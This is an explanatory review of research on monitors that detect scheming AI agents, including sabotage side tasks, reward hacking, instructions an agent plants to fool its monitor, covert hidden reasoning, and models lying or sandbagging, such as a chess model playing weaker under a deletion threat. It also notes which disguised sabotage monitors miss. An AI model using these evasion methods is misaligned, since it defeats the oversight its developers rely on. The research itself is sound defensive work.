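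Refinement worked well when it started from the one-sentence prompt. On Gloom it produced a prompt that scored 0.895 on ControlArena, the highest score in the main experiments. But the two prompts found by simple selection scored 0.863 and 0.889, so the extra work added little. When refinement started from a prompt that had already won the selection on Gloom, it raised scores on synthetic transcripts but left ControlArena scores unchanged. The exception was STRIDE, where refinement by hand gave a statistically significant improvement over the selected prompt.

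Storf and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that an instruction in a prompt affects how the model judges every transcript. An instruction to be more suspicious of deleted files, for example, also applies to transcripts in which deleting files is part of the job. Each correction therefore tended to create new errors elsewhere.

Software that rewrites prompts automatically did no better. It counts each verdict as right or wrong at a threshold of 5, so it doesn't directly optimise the ranking of transcripts at low false alarm rates. The researchers doubt that this limitation caused the plateau, since their manual methods used partial AUROC, which measures that ranking, and levelled off too.

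One of the automatically written prompts shows what overfitting can look like. It contains separate advice for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. The ControlArena agents don't moderate content or hire anyone, so much of this advice is at best irrelevant to monitoring them. In their summary of the work, Storf and colleagues recommend having several models write a varied set of prompts, testing these on synthetic transcripts, choosing the best and stopping there.

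### Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6

Fine-tuning might succeed where prompts fail, because it can adjust a model's judgement of particular cases without making it more suspicious of everything. Storf and colleagues tested this on Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, because the fine-tuning services for leading closed models reject training data about scheming. They trained it with LoRA on all 2,000 synthetic transcripts, using a target score of 1 for every harmless transcript and 10 for every scheming one.

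The fine-tuned monitor reached a partial AUROC of 0.907 on ControlArena (95% confidence interval 0.897 to 0.916). Prompt selection on the same model had already gained 0.19 over the untuned model (interval 0.897 to 0.917), and fine-tuning did not significantly improve on that. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 0.853 and 0.866 because the Kimi experiments excluded transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens. The excluded transcripts made up 45% of SHADE-Arena and were probably among the hardest.

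The results by environment, again in partial AUROC, are more informative than the overall score.

| Monitor based on Kimi K2.6 | BashBench | AgentDojo | Infrastructure-as-Code | RogueEval | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.977 | 0.731 | 0.922 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Prompt selection | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Refinement by hand | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.788 | 0.739 |
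| Automatic rewriting | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.737 | 0.826 |

The untuned model already did so well on BashBench and Infrastructure-as-Code that tuning improved it little. Nearly all the gain came from the other three environments. Tuning brought the monitor close to a perfect score on AgentDojo, but the tuned monitor still missed a good deal of sabotage on RogueEval and SHADE-Arena. At least for this model, those two environments are therefore mostly what limits performance. The tuning methods also differ more on these two than their similar overall scores suggest. Automatic rewriting did worst on RogueEval and best on SHADE-Arena, while refinement by hand did the reverse.

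The experiment is a weak test of fine-tuning because the training was very gentle. At higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, the model began to copy the two answers it had seen in training. At the highest rate, about 87% of its scores were soon either 1 or 10. A monitor that gives only extreme scores can't separate the most suspicious transcripts from the merely odd ones. In a separate test on synthetic transcripts, limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to yes or no answers, instead of the whole scale from 1 to 10, lowered its performance from 0.905 to about 0.27.

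To avoid this collapse, the researchers chose the second-lowest of five learning rates. Performance on held-out synthetic transcripts peaked after 20 steps of 32 examples each, about a third of one pass through the data. A model trained this briefly probably changes little, so a large improvement over a good prompt would be surprising. Storf and colleagues call the result a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. They tested only one base model and one LoRA configuration. They did not try training targets between 1 and 10, which might have preserved the graded scores, or reinforcement learning with a reward matched to partial AUROC.

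### Whether distribution shift explains the ceiling

Storf and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, meaning the many small differences between synthetic and real transcripts, can't fully explain the ceiling. If it were the cause, a monitor tuned on ControlArena itself should do better. They tuned one on 1,000 ControlArena transcripts that were not in the test set, searching over prompts and models and then doing one round of refinement by hand. It reached only 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.83.

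The low score of 0.81 for the monitor tuned on ControlArena transcripts is itself a reason for caution. The searches on synthetic data had already found a prompt and a model that together score 0.866 on the same test. A good search on ControlArena transcripts should have found that combination, if it was among the candidates, or a better one, but this search settled on a worse one. If the formula for the share of gain recovered used 0.735 as the untrained score and 0.81 as the target-trained score, the STRIDE monitor would have recovered about 175% of the possible gain.

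One likely reason is that the 1,000 transcripts came from only some of the five environments, so the test still included environments unfamiliar to the monitor. Scores vary so much between environments that a prompt that does well on BashBench and Infrastructure-as-Code could easily be mediocre on RogueEval. The single round of refinement may also have been too little, or it may have hurt performance, as refining good prompts did elsewhere. The experiment makes it less likely that a quick prompt search on realistic data would exceed the ceiling. It did not test a monitor fine-tuned on transcripts from all five environments, a comparison that would separate distribution shift from other causes.

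Missing information is another possible cause. The monitors had access to the agents' actions but not their written reasoning. When the researchers added the reasoning, the monitors caught additional cases where the reasoning described the agent's side task but the tool calls showed no evidence of it. Tuning on actions alone would not help with those cases.

The harmful steps that monitors still missed often looked like ordinary technical work or excessive helpfulness. Monitors did better when the code was needlessly complicated or when what the agent told the user didn't match what it did. Some agents also made detection easier by carelessly mentioning in code comments that they were trying to be subtle. An agent with its own reasons to hide might be more careful than one following a researcher's instructions, so the scores could overstate how well these monitors would detect real scheming.

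### From sabotage to reward hacking

Storf and colleagues checked by hand that all the side tasks in ControlArena fit the definition used for the synthetic transcripts, so their experiment mainly tests monitors in new environments. The prototype in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* comes closer to testing new misbehaviour, because its training examples contained sabotage and its test examples contained reward hacking.

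The training transcripts came from four ControlArena environments. Storf and colleagues later used three of them, BashBench, RogueEval and Infrastructure-as-Code, as test environments. In the fourth, agents solved programming exercises and planted a backdoor that made the program return a wrong result for one particular input. The researchers wrote nine prompts and combined the best parts of the top three into a tenth. They then tried the top three and the combined prompt with three language models. The combined prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best. This monitor also read the agent's reasoning where it was available, unlike the monitors of Storf and colleagues.

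For the test, agents worked on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, with prompts that encouraged them to cheat. Some prompts said that the code review system was switched off. The monitor's AUROC was 0.993 on the training transcripts and 0.939 on the SWE-bench transcripts. That looks like a modest drop for a monitor that had been given no labelled examples of reward hacking.

A reader asked in the comments on the post how an untrained monitor would have done. The researchers replied that the nearest thing they had was their first prompt, which scored 0.935 on the same test, so tuning on sabotage had added 0.004. The high test score is therefore little evidence of transfer, because it mostly reflects how well a capable model detects this kind of cheating when simply asked.

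The combined prompt was also written with cheating in mind, and instructs the model to look for agents that exploit weaknesses in evaluations, change how success is measured or hide their failures. The labelled examples contained only sabotage tasks, but the person writing the prompt already knew about reward hacking. A monitor trained this way can contain knowledge that didn't come from its training data, which makes it hard to say which kinds of misbehaviour are new to it.

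The labels are another problem. No code could check whether an agent had cheated on SWE-bench, so the researchers used language models prompted to look for particular kinds of cheating, and people reviewed the unclear cases. A reader objected that this is circular, because cheating that every language model overlooks would never be labelled, and the monitor's failure to catch it would never be counted. The researchers replied that their labelling models had an advantage because they had information about the environment and looked for specific tricks. But the monitor also influenced the labelling procedure, because it flagged cheating that an early version had missed, and the researchers then broadened the search. They also left out transcripts whose labels they would have had to change, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

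In the post's hypothetical example of this bias, 4% of labels are wrong and the monitor catches 60% of those. Correcting the ones it caught would inflate its measured accuracy by up to about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy is a different measure from AUROC, but a gain of 0.004 is clearly too small to interpret under such conditions. The code checks used by Storf and colleagues avoid this problem for sabotage, but they exclude every attempt that failed.

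Another reader pointed out that a monitor might score everything much lower in a new environment. AUROC would stay high, but a threshold chosen on the training data would miss most of the misbehaviour. The researchers agreed and said they would add a fixed-threshold test. Partial AUROC has the same limitation, so a developer can't use the 0.853 and 0.866 to choose a threshold for an environment with no labelled transcripts.

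## Training on harmful user requests and testing on agent sabotage

Storf and colleagues had to generate scheming transcripts because real ones hardly exist. Martin and Roger asked whether a developer could instead train a monitor on a more familiar kind of data, conversations in which a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. Learning to check such conversations against a written description might also make a model better at checking an agent's transcript against a different description. This largely worked. A monitor trained only on requests for help with hacking and fraud gained most of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have given. But the same training also made the model prone to answering the question it was trained on when its prompt contained a different one.

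### Training on a single token

Martin and Roger mostly used open Qwen3 models, the family that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned. Each training example consists of a prompt with a description of what to flag, the text to judge, and the correct answer, 1 or 0. The model reads all of it, but the training adjusts the weights only according to how well the model predicted the answer:

loss = −log P(correct answer)

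P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.11 if P was 0.9 and about 2.3 if P was 0.1, so a confident mistake changes the weights much more. This procedure doesn't teach the model to explain its verdict.

The description in the prompt changes with the task. For cyber harm, the model must flag requests for phishing emails or stolen passwords and allow questions about defence. For agent transcripts, the description covers side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight, and the model must compare what the user requested with what the agent did and reported. A monitor trained on cyber harm therefore has a description of agent sabotage when it is tested, even though its training included no examples. The experiment doesn't test whether monitors catch misbehaviour that the prompt doesn't describe, although "sabotage" is a broad term that covers many kinds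 of misbehaviour.

The trained monitors' performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the description or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0. The trained model's verdicts on individual transcripts also varied less between the two answer formats than the untrained model's did.

### Five datasets

| Dataset | Examples | What the monitor reads | What it should flag |
|---|---|---|---|
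| Cyber harm | 50,000 | A user's request and a chatbot's reply | Requests for help with hacking, fraud or stalking |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | A user's request and a chatbot's reply | Requests for help with chemical weapons |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | An agent's messages and tool calls on a task | Unrequested side tasks |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | A review from the website IMDB | One of two sentiments, positive or negative |
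| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | A biology question and a model's reasoning about it | Hidden work on an unrelated maths problem |

Language models wrote the cyber and chemical conversations. For each set, they started from 10 one-sentence descriptions of users and 200 scenarios, half harmful and half harmless, so the conversations are less varied than you might expect from their number. The models were also told to avoid ambiguous cases. Real requests are often ambiguous, but these conversations only had to serve as training data for a different task.

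The ControlArena transcripts come from Storf and colleagues. Martin and Roger trained on two of the environments, RogueEval and AgentDojo, and held out BashBench and Infrastructure-as-Code for testing. They left out SHADE-Arena because its transcripts are very long.

The covert reasoning data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers gave models a biology question. In some cases they added a maths problem and told the models, in various ways, to hide their work on it. Martin and Roger removed the cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not find the maths even when it knew both tasks, since no monitor can detect work that leaves no trace in the text. The test therefore covers only cases in which the models did not fully hide the maths.

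### How much of the gain transferred

Training on cyber harm raised the untrained model's score by 75% as much as training on ControlArena did. Less closely related data produced smaller gains.

The 75% is relative to the ControlArena monitor, which was trained on RogueEval and AgentDojo but tested on BashBench and Infrastructure-as-Code. A monitor trained on the two test environments would probably score higher, which would make the recovered share smaller. The difference might be modest, though. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a monitor that checks web agents' transcripts against written policies. Its accuracy was around 93% in the domains it was trained on and averaged 90.8% in domains held out from training.

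Shared subject matter might explain some of the transfer. Hacking requests and sabotaged server configurations both involve malicious scripts, stolen access and hidden accounts. A model that learned to flag anything resembling an attack would catch an agent downloading malware, even if it didn't understand that the user hadn't asked for the download. But cyber harm training also transferred strongly to detecting covert reasoning, where a maths problem hidden in a biology answer has nothing to do with hacking. The model must have learned something more general, though not necessarily about deception, because training on film reviews also helped on that test.

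Cyber harm data were also useful as a supplement. Martin and Roger kept the amount of ControlArena data fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber harm conversations. Performance was still improving when there were 14 times as many cyber harm examples as ControlArena examples. This may be the study's most useful result for a developer with a few thousand agent transcripts, because it suggests that they can add many cheap conversations without losing the benefit of the transcripts.

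Choosing the training settings is harder, because performance depended heavily on the learning rate and the best rate differed between training mixes. A developer without labelled agent transcripts could not check which rate works best on them, so it would be worth reserving even a small labelled set for choosing the settings.

### What the tests leave out

Many of the experiments used a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger monitor might already catch most of the sabotage that training on cyber harm helps a small one catch. The training might or might not help the stronger monitor catch the sabotage it still misses.

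A better small monitor would still be useful. Small models cost less to run, and a developer who worries that its most capable models might scheme may not want one of them as the monitor. Martin and Roger discuss this use in terms of trusted monitors, which are models that developers consider too weak to scheme successfully.

Length also affects how well training carries over. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports that training on short excerpts of agent activity made a monitor better on short excerpts but not on long ones. Adding long excerpts to the training data fixed this, but only for the lengths the data covered. Training on cyber harm in single requests and replies did carry over to transcripts with many tool calls, so greater length doesn't always make a trained monitor fail. Without SHADE-Arena, it is unclear how far this extends.

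The misbehaviour was also artificial. The ControlArena agents pursued side tasks because Storf and colleagues had told them to, and the models in the covert reasoning data worked on a maths problem because METR had assigned it. In both tests, the misbehaviour is therefore a second task alongside the ordinary one, and the monitor is prompted to look for a second task. Many failures don't involve one. For example, an agent can cheat on its assigned task by writing the expected test results directly into a program. Comparing what the user requested with what the agent worked on might then reveal nothing odd.

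### A gain from film reviews

Training on film reviews improved the detection of covert reasoning, even though judging whether a critic liked a film seems unrelated to spotting hidden maths. Martin and Roger attribute part of the gain to the untrained model's poor calibration. A monitor is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the texts it gives a 70% chance of misbehaviour do contain misbehaviour. The untrained Qwen model was far from well calibrated when it had to answer immediately, and its scores were more balanced after training on any of the datasets.

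Calibration in this simple sense can't raise AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the untrained model were equally overconfident about every text, correcting that would shift all the scores without changing their order. The error that training corrected must therefore have varied from text to text. For example, the untrained model might have been more likely to answer 1 after long passages of reasoning, whatever they contained, and training on any yes-or-no task could reduce that bias. The film review result doesn't show whether training changed this bias or a different one.

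Part of a monitor's gain from training on cyber harm data may come from learning to give a sensible one-token answer, which a large model or a model allowed to reason could already do. The gain from training on film reviews is a rough measure of this part. On ControlArena, cyber harm data helped more than film reviews did, so learning the answer format does not explain the whole gain there.

A preliminary experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model built to reason before it answers, fits this account. When the model had to answer immediately, it scored near or below chance before training, and single-token training improved it a lot. When it could reason first, the gains were small, though more visible on a harder sabotage test outside the training data. This experiment is also the main evidence from outside the Qwen3 family, and Martin and Roger acknowledge that one family and a handful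 of tasks are a narrow basis for general claims.

### Reasoning and summaries after single-token training

Qwen3 models can answer immediately or reason first. Training the 8B model on immediate answers raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering.

Martin and Roger looked at the model's written reasoning to find out why. They had the model judge each transcript eight times. Before training, it mentioned the side task in only some of the attempts. After training, when it found a side task, it mentioned it in nearly every attempt, and it was more likely to give a high suspicion score when it noticed one. Scores for harmless transcripts also rose slightly, but stayed well below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

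The improvement was about as large as that from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises reasoning and is rewarded for correct verdicts. Combining the methods worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A model that had first gone through single-token training earned more reward at both the start and the end of reinforcement learning. Both methods used ControlArena transcripts, so the comparison is evidence of transfer from one way of answering to another within the same kind of misbehaviour.

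Other fine-tuned models have lost the ability to reason usefully. In *GRADE* (2026), which studies automatic evaluators of AI tutors, switching on reasoning after LoRA fine-tuning cut one measure of performance from 0.72 to 0.22. The model left its reasoning empty and solved the maths problems instead of labelling the tutor's answers. Performance recovered after training on expanded data. Developers who plan to train a model on immediate answers and deploy it with reasoning should therefore test the reasoning mode separately.

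Because the model judges better when it reasons, Martin and Roger could also train it without human labels. The model reasoned about each transcript and assigned a label, then learned to give that label immediately. After each pass through the data, the improved model relabelled all the transcripts. Its performance approached that of a model trained on correct labels. This method could help with new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has labelled yet, but Martin and Roger did not try it on harder tests. If the model always overlooks a certain trick, it will label that trick harmless and train on the wrong label.

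The effect on summaries is the best clue to what cyber harm training changes. Some monitoring systems have a model summarise long transcripts and pass on only the summaries. Martin and Roger had models summarise transcripts containing side tasks. Another model, which was given the side task, then checked whether the summary mentioned it and in what terms. For instance, a summary might mention "proactively updated security settings" or "an unrequested modification to the security policy".

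Training on ControlArena made the summaries mention the side task more often and describe it as suspicious more often. Training on cyber harm increased only how often they described it as suspicious. If the same is true of the model's verdicts, training on cyber harm mainly makes a monitor treat more of what it already notices as suspicious, and would do little to help it catch sabotage that the untrained model doesn't notice. Only summaries of transcripts with a side task were graded, so the results can't rule out that the trained model also describes harmless work in more suspicious terms.

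### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger found two ways in which a monitor trained on cyber harm alone failed to follow its prompt.

In one pattern, which the paper calls overflowing, the prompt asked only about cyber harm, but the trained model also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation. The model had apparently learned to react to harm in general, or at least to more kinds of harm than the prompt described.

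A developer who wants to catch unforeseen misbehaviour might welcome overflowing, but can't control it through the prompt. Overflowing produces false alarms when a company uses separate monitors for different harms, with a different team responding to each, or when it allows some requests that another company would block. It also makes the monitor's errors harder to predict, since nobody specified which other harms the monitor would flag.

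The other failure is sticking, in which the trained model keeps answering the question it learned to associate with a kind of text, even after the prompt changes. Martin and Roger showed the model the familiar cyber harm conversations but replaced the description in the prompt with a new question, "Is the user French?" The model still flagged the conversations that involved cyber harm.

A company might fine-tune a monitor to find backdoors in its agent's transcripts and later ask it to look for stolen customer data in the same agent's work. The monitor could stick to its old answer here even if it did well on the transfer test, which seems harder because the transcripts are unfamiliar. The transfer test changed both the question and the texts, which gave the model less reason to fall back on its old answer. Developers therefore need to test monitors with new questions on both familiar and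 unfamiliar transcripts.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal the problem. After training on 42,000 cyber harm examples, the 8B model scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 0.854 before. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, didn't change measurably either. The failure appeared only when a new instruction came with the kind of text the model had trained on.

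*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same problem in image moderation. Models fine-tuned under a single content policy did badly under other policies. Some of those models also lost the basic ability to follow instructions, but the Qwen monitor did not.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models stick to a verdict when the policy changes. It paired the same image with policies that require opposite verdicts. For example, a medical site might allow a nude photograph that a family site must block. A model earns points only for changing its verdict when the policy requires it. Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, scored 1.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 45.5.

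### Instruction training and the order of training

To remedy this, Martin and Roger followed the classification training with training on general instruction following, in which the model practises answering all sorts of requests at length. Both overflowing and sticking largely disappeared, while most of the improvement in classification remained. A developer may therefore not need a specialised monitor, since they can add classification data to a general model's training and still use the model for other tasks.

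The order matters because the two kinds of example differ so much in length. A classification example trains the model on one token, while the instruction examples had answers of about 4,000 tokens. If a batch contains one of each and every token counts equally, the share of the loss that comes from classification is

w / (w + 4,000)

where w is the weight given to the classification token. With w = 1, the share is 0.025%, and the classification example has almost no influence on the update. Martin and Roger found that mixing in more instruction data did indeed wear away the benefit of classification training.

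Doing all the classification training first avoids this, because no batch contains both kinds of example. In one test, the benefit remained after training on only 5,000 classification examples and then 200,000 instruction examples. Another solution is to keep the mixture but multiply the classification loss. Martin and Roger used a factor of 125, which would raise the share in the example above to 3%.

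Putting instruction training last probably also reduces sticking, since the model ends its training by practising how to read what each new prompt asks for. The benefit of classification training lasted much better in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters than in the 8B model. Martin and Roger lacked the resources to repeat the larger model's training with different settings, so it is unclear how reliable the difference is.

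There are other ways to teach a monitor to read its prompt. Song and colleagues trained on the same kind of pairs they used for testing. For each image, they added a penalty unless the model's score under the blocking policy exceeded its score under the permissive policy by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin − (score when blocked − score when allowed))

Because the image is the same in both cases, the model can reduce the penalty only by using the policy text. The 7B model scored 72.1 on policy changes, well above GPT-5.4, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% under policies of the kind used in training to 69.9% under held-out ones. A similar method for agents would pair one transcript with two questions that have opposite answers, such as whether the agent changed any access rights and whether it changed any without permission.

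Variety in the training rules may also help. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a monitor, also based on Qwen3, that improved on safety categories absent from its training rules after training on many different rules. But adding rules that all resemble each other isn't enough. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small monitor's score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other benchmarks rose only slightly.

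### Instructions planted in the transcript

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a monitor based on a language model may follow instructions in the transcript about how to answer. An agent trying to hide its sabotage could write such instructions into its own messages.

The untrained Qwen model was very vulnerable to planted instructions. Martin and Roger added such instructions to the user messages in some of the cyber harm conversations, trained a monitor on the modified dataset, and tested it on BashBench transcripts with similar instructions in the agent's messages. The training made the monitor more robust, even though the subject, the type of transcript and the position of the planted text all differed from the training data.

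The extra examples helped but were not strictly necessary. Monitors trained on varied data without any planted instructions did almost as well at some learning rates, but not at others. The main benefit of the extra examples was therefore that good performance depended less on the choice of learning rate. This matters to a developer who has no attacked transcripts to test on when choosing the rate.

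Martin and Roger used fixed tests, inserting text into finished transcripts that resembled what the monitor was trained on. No agent changed its approach after seeing which attempts failed, or learned through its own training what the monitor misses. Earlier work on probes by Kramár and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since their improvements did little against attackers who adapted. Robustness to a familiar kind of inserted text in a new position is useful, but an adaptive agent could look for a kind that the monitor was never trained on.

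## Training models to report their own lies and misconduct

The monitors discussed so far judge another system's work from the outside. Developers could instead train a model to report on itself, since a model that has lied or planted a backdoor may have information about it that no outside reader has. Two groups have tested this, with nearly opposite results. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise some types of their own lies and found that they improved little on other types. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. The agents kept calling it in unfamiliar environments, and even when they misbehaved without being told to.

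### Checking a lie against a neutral answer

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so Hopkins and colleagues needed evidence of what a model believed. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer. Then they asked again under pressure and looked for answers that contradicted the first. They followed up with "Are you sure?" to see whether the model stood by its claim. Finally, they had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with access to the correct answers.

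The researchers built 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The main types of lie were:

- Factual lies, in which the model contradicts something it stated correctly when asked neutrally.
- Sandbagging, which means denying an ability or deliberately performing badly. In one setting, a chess program reads that its operators will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200, and it picks the weaker of two moves.
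- Unfaithful reasoning. Worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. It then chooses a wrong answer with a star and defends the choice without mentioning the star.
- Sycophancy, in which the model drops its stated belief to agree with the user.
- Roleplay. A spokesperson for a drug company, for instance, blames a recall on packaging because a manager wants to avoid talk of contamination.

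How often models lied depended mostly on the setting. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging cases, but in fewer than about 32% of the sycophancy cases.

In the published examples, the honest and dishonest answers usually follow different prompts. The honest chess player's prompt includes its skill level, which is above 1,800, while the dishonest player's prompt includes the deletion threat. A detector could tell these two transcripts apart by the threat alone, without assessing whether the move was a lie. If many of the training examples share this pattern, they encourage shortcut learning.

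### Training on half of the lie types

Hopkins and colleagues chose to fine-tune Google's open Gemma-3 models because they had room to improve. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter version had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Like Martin and Roger, the researchers used LoRA and single-token answers. The model read a transcript ending with a question such as "Did you lie?" and learned to answer A for yes or B for no. Each training set had about 5,000 examples. The researchers trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half.

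AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training for longer didn't close the gap. Training on one type of lie didn't transfer to the others, and combining several datasets didn't help.

The share of the possible gain that transferred depends on the baseline. If the untrained model also scored 0.60 on the held-out types, and training on those types would have raised its score to 0.95, the detectors recovered between 29% and 43% of the gain. But 0.60 is a low baseline, because the same model scored higher with better prompts. Measured against prompted models, the fine-tuned detectors recovered almost none of the gain, because they were barely better on new lies.

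Qwen3-235B, a larger open model with 235 billion parameters, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone. This score appears to measure how well it recognised its own lies, which may have been easier to spot than Gemma's. The score left so little room for improvement that the researchers' attempts to fine-tune models of this size were inconclusive.

Martin and Roger had used the same kind of single-token training on hacking requests, and it transferred substantially to agent sabotage. The method therefore doesn't rule out transfer, and the failure probably comes from the task, the data or the model.

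### From drawing to chess

A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters transferred well to models deliberately playing chess badly. Detectors trained on sycophancy worked reasonably well on other variants of sycophancy. But detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay, and those trained on other types of lie almost never recognised sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than whether they involved the same category of lie.

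The drawing and chess pair supports this conclusion less than it first seems to. Both settings involve a model hiding an ability, which is how the researchers define sandbagging, so the transfer also fits their categories. The texts also differ a good deal, since one model says it can't draw and the other just plays a bad move. The failure to transfer between factual lies and roleplay is better evidence. Both kinds of scenario come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, and a detector that had learned what lying is should have caught lies in both. Even so, the comparison apparently rests on a judgement about which settings look alike. Fixing a measure of similarity before training would make the test stronger.

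Surface features have misled other detectors. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models. It caught only 2% once they controlled for which model had written the text, because it had learned to recognise the model. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this risk by using lies that each model had produced itself, although they also tried adding examples from other sources.

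### Three explanations for the failure

The first explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When Gemma follows a star and then explains its choice, the computation that produces the explanation may not have access to the star's influence. The explanation would then be an honest guess, and training could not teach the model to report a cause it can't detect. Consistent with this, even detectors trained on unfaithful reasoning missed some cases of it.

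But the detector reads the whole transcript, including the stars. Without any insight into the model's computation, a person given the same text could work out that the model had been following the stars. Lack of access also can't explain the failures on factual lies, because there the model has already shown that it can give the correct answer. It explains the failures on at most some of the lie types, and Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states to test this explanation.

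The second explanation is that some of the lies were reflexes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes strategic deception, which aims to change what someone believes, from a learned response to a cue. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Strategic and reflexive falsehoods may have little in common inside the model, so a detector trained on one could miss the other.

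Smith and colleagues recommend telling them apart by changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour follows the model's apparent beliefs about its audience. Hopkins and colleagues offer less direct evidence. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model favours a text because it appears to be its own, it changed 46% of them. This shows that the original labels were poor, but not that the behaviour was a reflex. A model that is unsure of an answer may also change it at random between attempts.

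The third explanation is that the prompt changed what the model believed. After Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If a prompt can change a model's beliefs, an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be sincere. The MASK roles were easier to undo, since telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always brought it back to its real identity.

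Gemma may differ from Gemini here. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. Three rated most sets of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, but Gemma 3 27B did not. A model that finds a role plausible might adopt the beliefs that come with it, in which case some of Gemma's supposed lies were sincere. It might equally treat the user as real and try to deceive them. Nobody has tested which happened in the lie-detector experiment.

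### Detecting lies when the belief is known

If detectors failed only because of reflexes and changed beliefs, they should do well on models whose beliefs researchers have verified. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came close to testing this. They fine-tuned 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model uses feminine word forms when it translates a user's English sentence into French, because it was trained to believe that the user is a woman. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief.

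Three detectors were trained on lies that prompts had instructed models to tell. The first is a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" with yes or no. The second is a probe that reads the original answer. The third uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

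| Detector | Lies that a prompt induced | Lies that fine-tuning induced |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors got much worse even though the beliefs were well documented, so doubtful beliefs are unlikely to be the only reason that lie detectors fail to transfer. This evidence is indirect because none of these detectors is a fine-tuned language model like Gemma.

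Part of the drop comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. At that threshold, the probe on the original answer was hardly better than guessing, though it still ranked the fine-tuned lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75.

The researchers also gave an ordinary model the gender secret through its prompt instead of training. The probe on "Did you lie?" then kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two detectors stayed near chance. It therefore seems that the first probe fails because of the fine-tuning that produced the lie, while the other two fail on this style of lying in general.

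A prompted monitor that read the models' written reasoning did best on the fine-tuned lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers had looked for the hidden belief in that same reasoning when they selected the cases. This gave the monitor an advantage that it would lose against a model that didn't write down what it was hiding.

### What the label revisions can and can't explain

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies automatically, for example by checking whether a model's answers got worse after a threat or moved towards the user's opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed these labels and changed about 25% of them. Most of the changed labels were for the two kinds of sycophancy, where the automatic method had counted random changes of answer as lies.

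The revised labels are better but not certain. One of the researchers checked five to ten examples per category by hand. She agreed with GPT-5 on all ten examples of sycophancy, but on only seven of ten for unfaithful reasoning and six of ten for games. With so few examples, the true rates of agreement could be quite different.

Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. If a share e of both the lies and the honest answers have the wrong label at random, a detector that always recognises the truth gets

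AUROC = (1 − e)² + e(1 − e) = 1 − e

The first term covers the pairs in which both labels are right. The second covers the pairs in which one label is wrong. Both answers in such a pair are lies or both are honest, so the detector is scored as correct half the time. With 25% of labels wrong, the limit would be 0.75, which is where the detectors levelled off on new lies.

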